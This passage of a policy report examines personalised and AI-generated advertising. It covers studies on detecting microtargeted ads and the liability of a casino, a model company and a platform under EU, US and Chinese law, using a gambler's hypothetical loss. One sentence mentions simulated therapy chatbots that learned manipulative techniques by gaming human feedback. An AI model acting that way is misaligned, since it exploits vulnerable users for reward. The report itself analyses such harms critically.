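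### Training people to spot matched advertisements

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* tested whether people can learn to recognise advertisements aimed at their own personality. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues showed participants ten advertisements from the beauty campaign that Matz and colleagues had run on Facebook, five for extraverts and five for introverts. Participants judged whether each one was targeted at people like them, and guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers randomly varied what participants did before making these judgements. They analysed data from 284 British women aged 18 to 40 in the first experiment and 544 people in the second.

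| What participants did first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Completed an unrelated questionnaire and got their result | 64% |
| Completed an extraversion questionnaire and got their result | 90% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Read an unrelated description | 70% |
| Read an unrelated description and completed that questionnaire | 67% |
| Read a description of extraversion | 72% |
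| Read a description of extraversion and completed that questionnaire | 83% |

Answering questions about oneself helped, even when people were not shown a result, while reading about the trait barely helped. A general notice that "advertisers may use your personality" is therefore unlikely to teach people much. A short self-test might help, and it could be offered on an independent website or as a printed checklist without a platform's cooperation.

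The 90% figure comes from a very favourable test. Participants had just learned which trait mattered and which side of it they were on, and the advertisements had slogans as plain as "Love the spotlight". Real advertisements come without those hints and could target any of dozens of characteristics. The researchers also measured only whether people could spot the matching, not whether spotting it made them harder to persuade. Carrella and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would, because matched advertisements kept most of their advantage even when the popup told people about the match.

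### Limiting the profile

Another approach is to limit the personal data a sender can use. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not use profiling. Choosing it would stop a feed from using someone's clicks on angry videos to show them more. But a sender can still match a message to the page somebody is reading, and a chatbot can still respond to what they have just said. Personal information also added very little to the effect of the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. If those results apply more widely, switching off a chatbot's stored profile would barely reduce its persuasive power.

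Letting people inspect and edit their profile works best when the profile is written in sentences. ChatGPT's users, for example, can delete a memory they find intrusive, though they have to go looking for it. People cannot usefully edit an embedding, which is a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. Deleting a label such as "interested in loans" may not change the numbers that predict a click on a loan advertisement. Correcting a profile protects a person from decisions based on false information, but it also makes tailoring more effective.

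Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that would warn users what a message might reveal and suggest different wording before a sensitive fact gets into their profile. It relies on open language models trained to imitate how ChatGPT creates memories. For example, somebody about to type "I have epilepsy, can I drive?" could instead ask about the driving rules for people with epilepsy. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user, while keeping roughly the same meaning. However, the models' memories were only about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's own. Rewording single questions also gives little protection against inferences from a long history, such as those that Zaman and Garimella tested.

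A company could also restrict how its model uses the information it has. For example, it could forbid an AI sales assistant from using a customer's distress to persuade them, then test this by running the same conversation with and without the distress. Only the company, or an auditor with access to the model, could test this thoroughly. A rule that only limits what information is stored would be weaker, and OpenAI's rule has not reliably kept health information out of ChatGPT's memories.

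Removing a sensitive category from an advertising system's inputs does little if other data can stand in for it. A platform could instead limit disparities in who sees the advertisements, as Meta does for housing, and check, for example, whether loan advertisements go disproportionately to people in financial trouble. To run that check, it would have to estimate who is in financial trouble, which would create the kind of profile a predatory lender would want.

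## Who answers for it under the law

Suppose a licensed online casino in an EU country wants as many new deposits as its advertising budget will buy. It uses another company's language model to write 200 versions of an advertisement and uploads them to a social media platform. The platform's delivery system detects that one version, "Tonight could put it right", brings in the most money from people who scroll after midnight and have often clicked on betting advertisements. One of them is Luca, a warehouse worker, who opens an account and loses his savings of €9,000 in six weeks.

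Nobody set out to exploit Luca. The casino never asked for compulsive gamblers, the writing model had no information about him, and the platform stored no label marking him as a problem gambler.

| Company | What it intended | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | More deposits | That heavy gamblers supply much of its income | The goal, the budget and the choice of texts | Its instructions and Luca's betting record |
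| Model company | To sell a general writing tool | Probably nothing about this campaign | The model's training and safeguards | Safety documents and any logs it kept |
| Platform | More advertising revenue | Luca's history and which version worked on whom | Who saw which version | Luca's data and its delivery records |

A rule that applies only to a company with both motive and knowledge would not cover the casino, which had the clearest motive, or the platform, which knew the most.

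### Data protection and inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether stated by the person or inferred by software. Luca's embedding is therefore personal data as long as the platform can connect it to his account. He can ask for a copy of his data, and if he objects to its use for direct marketing, the company has to stop using it for that purpose.

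Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Big Five scores and impulsiveness are not on the list. Gambling disorder is a medical diagnosis, so a label identifying Luca as having it would count as health data. It is less clear whether a list of numbers that only correlates with the disorder would also count.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the categories broadly. In 2022 it ruled that they include data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it ruled that visits to websites on sensitive subjects can also count. Luca would have a good argument if the platform had used his visits to a site for recovering gamblers. Late-night scrolling is much weaker evidence of an illness, and the platform could reply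 that it never inferred one.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to European regulators' guidelines, most targeted advertising does not have such effects, but it can if it uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, which is close to Luca's situation. If Article 22 applies, the platform also has to explain how it used his data.

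Companies do not automatically avoid liability by dividing the work between them. In 2018 the Court held the operator of a Facebook fan page jointly responsible for Facebook's processing of visitors' data, although the operator received only anonymous statistics. A casino that sets the delivery system's goal may also share responsibility for profiling it never sees. Each company responsible for an unlawful use of data must compensate the victim for the full damage, and can then recover the other companies' shares from them. The model company is probably not liable under these rules, because it processed no data about Luca.

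A pending reform, the Digital Omnibus, could loosen the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. The existing GDPR therefore still applies.

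The governments' text would also presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would let large technology companies use all the data they have collected with almost no limits. That probably overstates the change for advertising, because the text keeps the right to object. But few people use that right, and a platform could easily describe its delivery system as AI.

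### The platform's own duties

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, even with the user's consent. It also bans profiled advertisements to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Luca is an adult, so he would again have to show that the platform's numbers amount to health data. The option of a feed without profiling would not help him much either, because he would have to find it and it might not change the advertisements.

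The Act's broader duties may be more useful. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their advertising systems, pose to public health and consumer protection. A regulator could ask whether betting advertisements go disproportionately to people who show signs of compulsive gambling. If a platform's response breached the Act, the fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover.

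Platforms are generally not liable for illegal material that other people post unless they know about it. But in 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that eBay could lose the equivalent protection if it had helped to optimise or promote sellers' offers. Choosing which of 200 advertisements to show Luca looks more like promotion than storage. The platform's position would be weaker still if its own software had written the advertisement, as Meta's tools can do. Automation may make some cases simpler because the same company writes and delivers the advertisement.

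### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a case meets four conditions:

- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
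- The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It can cover a system that learned such techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as the simulated therapy chatbots did. The guidelines, which do not bind courts, also give the example of personalised messages that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, if the harm is significant.

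Luca's loss would probably be significant enough. The guidelines include financial harm and take into account how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But they also require a material and significant effect on individuals in each case, so a system that manipulated a million people into wasting €5 each might fall below the threshold, even though the losses would total €5 million.

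Proving that a system used a manipulative technique would be harder. The casino could call "Tonight could put it right" ordinary persuasion, which the Act allows. The line might look harmless on a poster, but it became much more troubling when the delivery system sent it to people who had been chasing their losses. One AI system wrote the line and another chose Luca, so each company could blame the other's system. A regulator's best case would be against the delivery system, which chose both the version and the person.

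The platform could argue that any manipulation was incidental. Under the guidelines, this defence works only if the provider took appropriate precautions against reasonably likely harm. The guidelines also call for the model company to guard against foreseeable misuse, but writing a betting slogan on request is not obviously misuse. Complying with data protection law can help a company defend itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A valid consent banner might therefore count in the platform's favour even if Luca clicked through it at one in the morning.

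Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses. Severe gambling disorder might count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation, but loneliness, grief or a bad night would be hard to fit into any of the listed categories.

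The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of it would go to Luca. Under the guidelines, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Enforcement has started slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The first test of the Act's enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

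### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes closest to describing what happened to Luca. Under the directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. But the trader has to be aware of that misfortune or circumstance. The casino can truthfully say it was unaware, and the platform can say its software predicted only deposits.

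On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page had described the plan as an effort to tackle unfair personalisation, especially where companies exploit vulnerabilities. The proposal is narrower, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Article 12 would extend the two bans on profiled advertising to traders that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

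Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The ban might help Luca if the casino had offered him a personal bonus and a court treated the bonus as a price. Neither article would oblige a company to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which protects privacy but also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out.

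The proposal would define a vulnerable consumer by age, disability, credulity or a misfortune serious enough to impair judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that online vulnerability depends on the situation, since money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anybody responds to a sales pitch. Domínguez de Olazábal also argues that the proposal leaves too much to users, because it mostly requires companies to let them turn off addictive features such as autoplay. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default.

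Other parts of the proposal could still matter to Luca. It would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border breaches. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text before any of this becomes law, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

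### If the casino wanted votes

Stricter rules would apply if the casino had paid for advertisements against a referendum on gambling taxes. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers delivery as well as targeting, so a sponsor cannot avoid it by letting the platform choose the audience.

Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, a company may use personal data to target or deliver political ads online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. An inferred trait arguably fails this test, because the company worked it out rather than collecting it from the person. The regulation also bans profiling with special categories of data and requires a notice that names the sponsor and discloses the spending and any targeting.

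Google announced in 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU before these rules took effect, and Meta did the same in 2025. Both complained that the rules were too uncertain or difficult to apply. Their withdrawal blocks the kind of paid Facebook campaign that Cambridge Analytica ran for its clients, but it also deprives small parties and charities of a cheap way to reach voters. Politicians can still post for free, and the platforms' ranking systems determine who sees those posts.

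### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Its policy since 1980 has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it could pursue a case like the €5 example, which the AI Act might not cover.

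In Luca's case, the casino would argue that he could have avoided the loss by not gambling. The FTC could reply that he did not know software had selected him because of a habit he struggled to control. Luca himself could not sue under the FTC's statute, though many states' consumer laws allow private claims.

About twenty states have general privacy laws. California's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences about a person's psychological trends and predispositions. But Californians' right to opt out of targeted advertising mainly concerns data from other companies' websites and apps, so a platform could still use data about what Luca did on its own app. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that an algorithm infers from unrelated data, and it lets individuals sue. Suing under this law might be Luca's best legal option if the delivery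 system had in effect identified him as a compulsive gambler.

The platform would probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating it as the publisher of other people's content. Courts disagree about whether this law protects recommendations. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2019 that Facebook was still protected when its algorithms recommended content, while one in Philadelphia ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech.

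In a closer case, people who had lost money on casino-style apps sued Apple, Google and Meta. In 2022 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred their claims about promoting the apps, but not those about processing the payments. In 2024 another California judge let the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest pursue Meta over scam advertisements that used his image, because Meta's tools might have helped create them. Luca's claim would therefore be stronger if the platform had helped write the advertisement.

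### China

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms deal more directly with effects on users, banning models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags used to personalise them. Platforms that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state. Mainland China bans most gambling, but the rules could apply to a shopping app that kept finding compulsive buyers.

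A regulator would not have to find a person who intended the result, which avoids one of the main difficulties in Luca's case. The maximum fine under these rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but other Chinese laws allow larger ones. The rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", so the government limits commercial manipulation while using the same systems to spread its own messages.

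### Proving that the advertisement caused the loss

Even if the platform broke a rule, Luca would need to show that this caused his loss. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 people like him would have lost their savings without the advertisement, and 60 did so after seeing it. If the advertisement never prevented a loss, the chance that it caused any one of those 60 losses is

(60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

Many courts require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the damage. All 60 people would fail that test, although the advertisement ruined 20 of them. They could pass it on statistics alone only if the advertisement had more than doubled the risk.

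Luca could not even calculate the one-third. That would require comparing about 1,900 people who saw the advertisement with a similar number of randomly chosen people who did not, and only the platform could easily arrange this. EU law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, which spreads the cost of a case but does not provide the missing evidence.

New EU product liability rules will make other cases easier to prove. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the damage. The rules compensate people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property or data, but not for lost savings. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which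 would have eased the burden of proof in some other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When the company is sold

A profile can outlast the company that made it. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that the attorneys general of 42 US states had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, the buyer will get users' data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

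US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information mainly when the sale would break the company's own privacy policy, and many policies allow such sales. The law defines personal information mainly as contact details and other facts that identify someone. A note that a user is lonely or gambles at night may not be covered, though it could be worth more to a buyer than an email address. Under the GDPR, the buyer would need a lawful basis for using the data and could not freely use it for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

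Deleting a profile does not remove what a model has learned from it. The FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy models as well as data, as it did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum. In Luca's case, this would mean deleting the part of the delivery system that learned which people to send betting advertisements to, which may be impossible without retraining the whole system.

### Proposals and objections

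The European consumer organisation BEUC wants protection against unfair personalisation. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that companies trade in profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". A general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities would fill the gap in Article 12. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) objects that special rules for vulnerable groups are redundant and do real harm to privacy.

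Luca's case suggests that such rules are not redundant, because each existing rule depends on a category, an awareness or a technique that would be difficult to prove. The privacy objection is stronger, because a company would have to identify every vulnerable user in order to protect them. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by testing a sample of volunteers. The volunteers could complete a questionnaire about gambling, and an auditor could then check whether those with gambling problems saw more betting advertisements than the others.

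Another proposal is to make the company that controls the optimisation prove that it took reasonable care. This would put the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence, and it would not matter that intent was spread over several companies. But people who merely regret a purchase could also bring claims, and companies might respond by keeping fewer records. The law could limit the rule to products with well-known risks, such as gambling and high-interest loans, and treat missing records as evidence against the company.

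The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as *information fiduciaries*, with a duty like a doctor's or lawyer's not to use people's data against them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A duty not to exploit users' known weaknesses would be easier to meet than full loyalty, but the law would still have to define exploitation.

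Any legal definition of manipulation raises a problem of free expression, because officials who can punish "manipulative" messages could use that power against campaigners they dislike. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, because it restricted speech. US courts may therefore also strike down rules about which data a seller may use, but such rules give officials less control over opinions than rules about what a message may contain.

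Briefly's *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?* reports the objection that limits on personalised advertising would also raise costs for small businesses. There is good evidence for this. In an experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that losing data from outside the platform would raise the median cost of gaining a customer from about $44 to $60. Small advertisers seemed to suffer more than most. This is a strong argument against banning all profiled advertising, but a much weaker one against a ban limited to advertisements for gambling or expensive credit, which would not affect a business such as a local bakery.

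Governments can also limit the damage without deciding whether anyone was manipulated. Germany generally caps a person's deposits at €1,000 a month across all licensed gambling sites. Under that rule, Luca could not have lost €9,000 on licensed sites in six weeks, however well the advertisement suited him. He could still have gone to an unlicensed site. Such a cap also works only where lawmakers can identify the dangerous product in advance.
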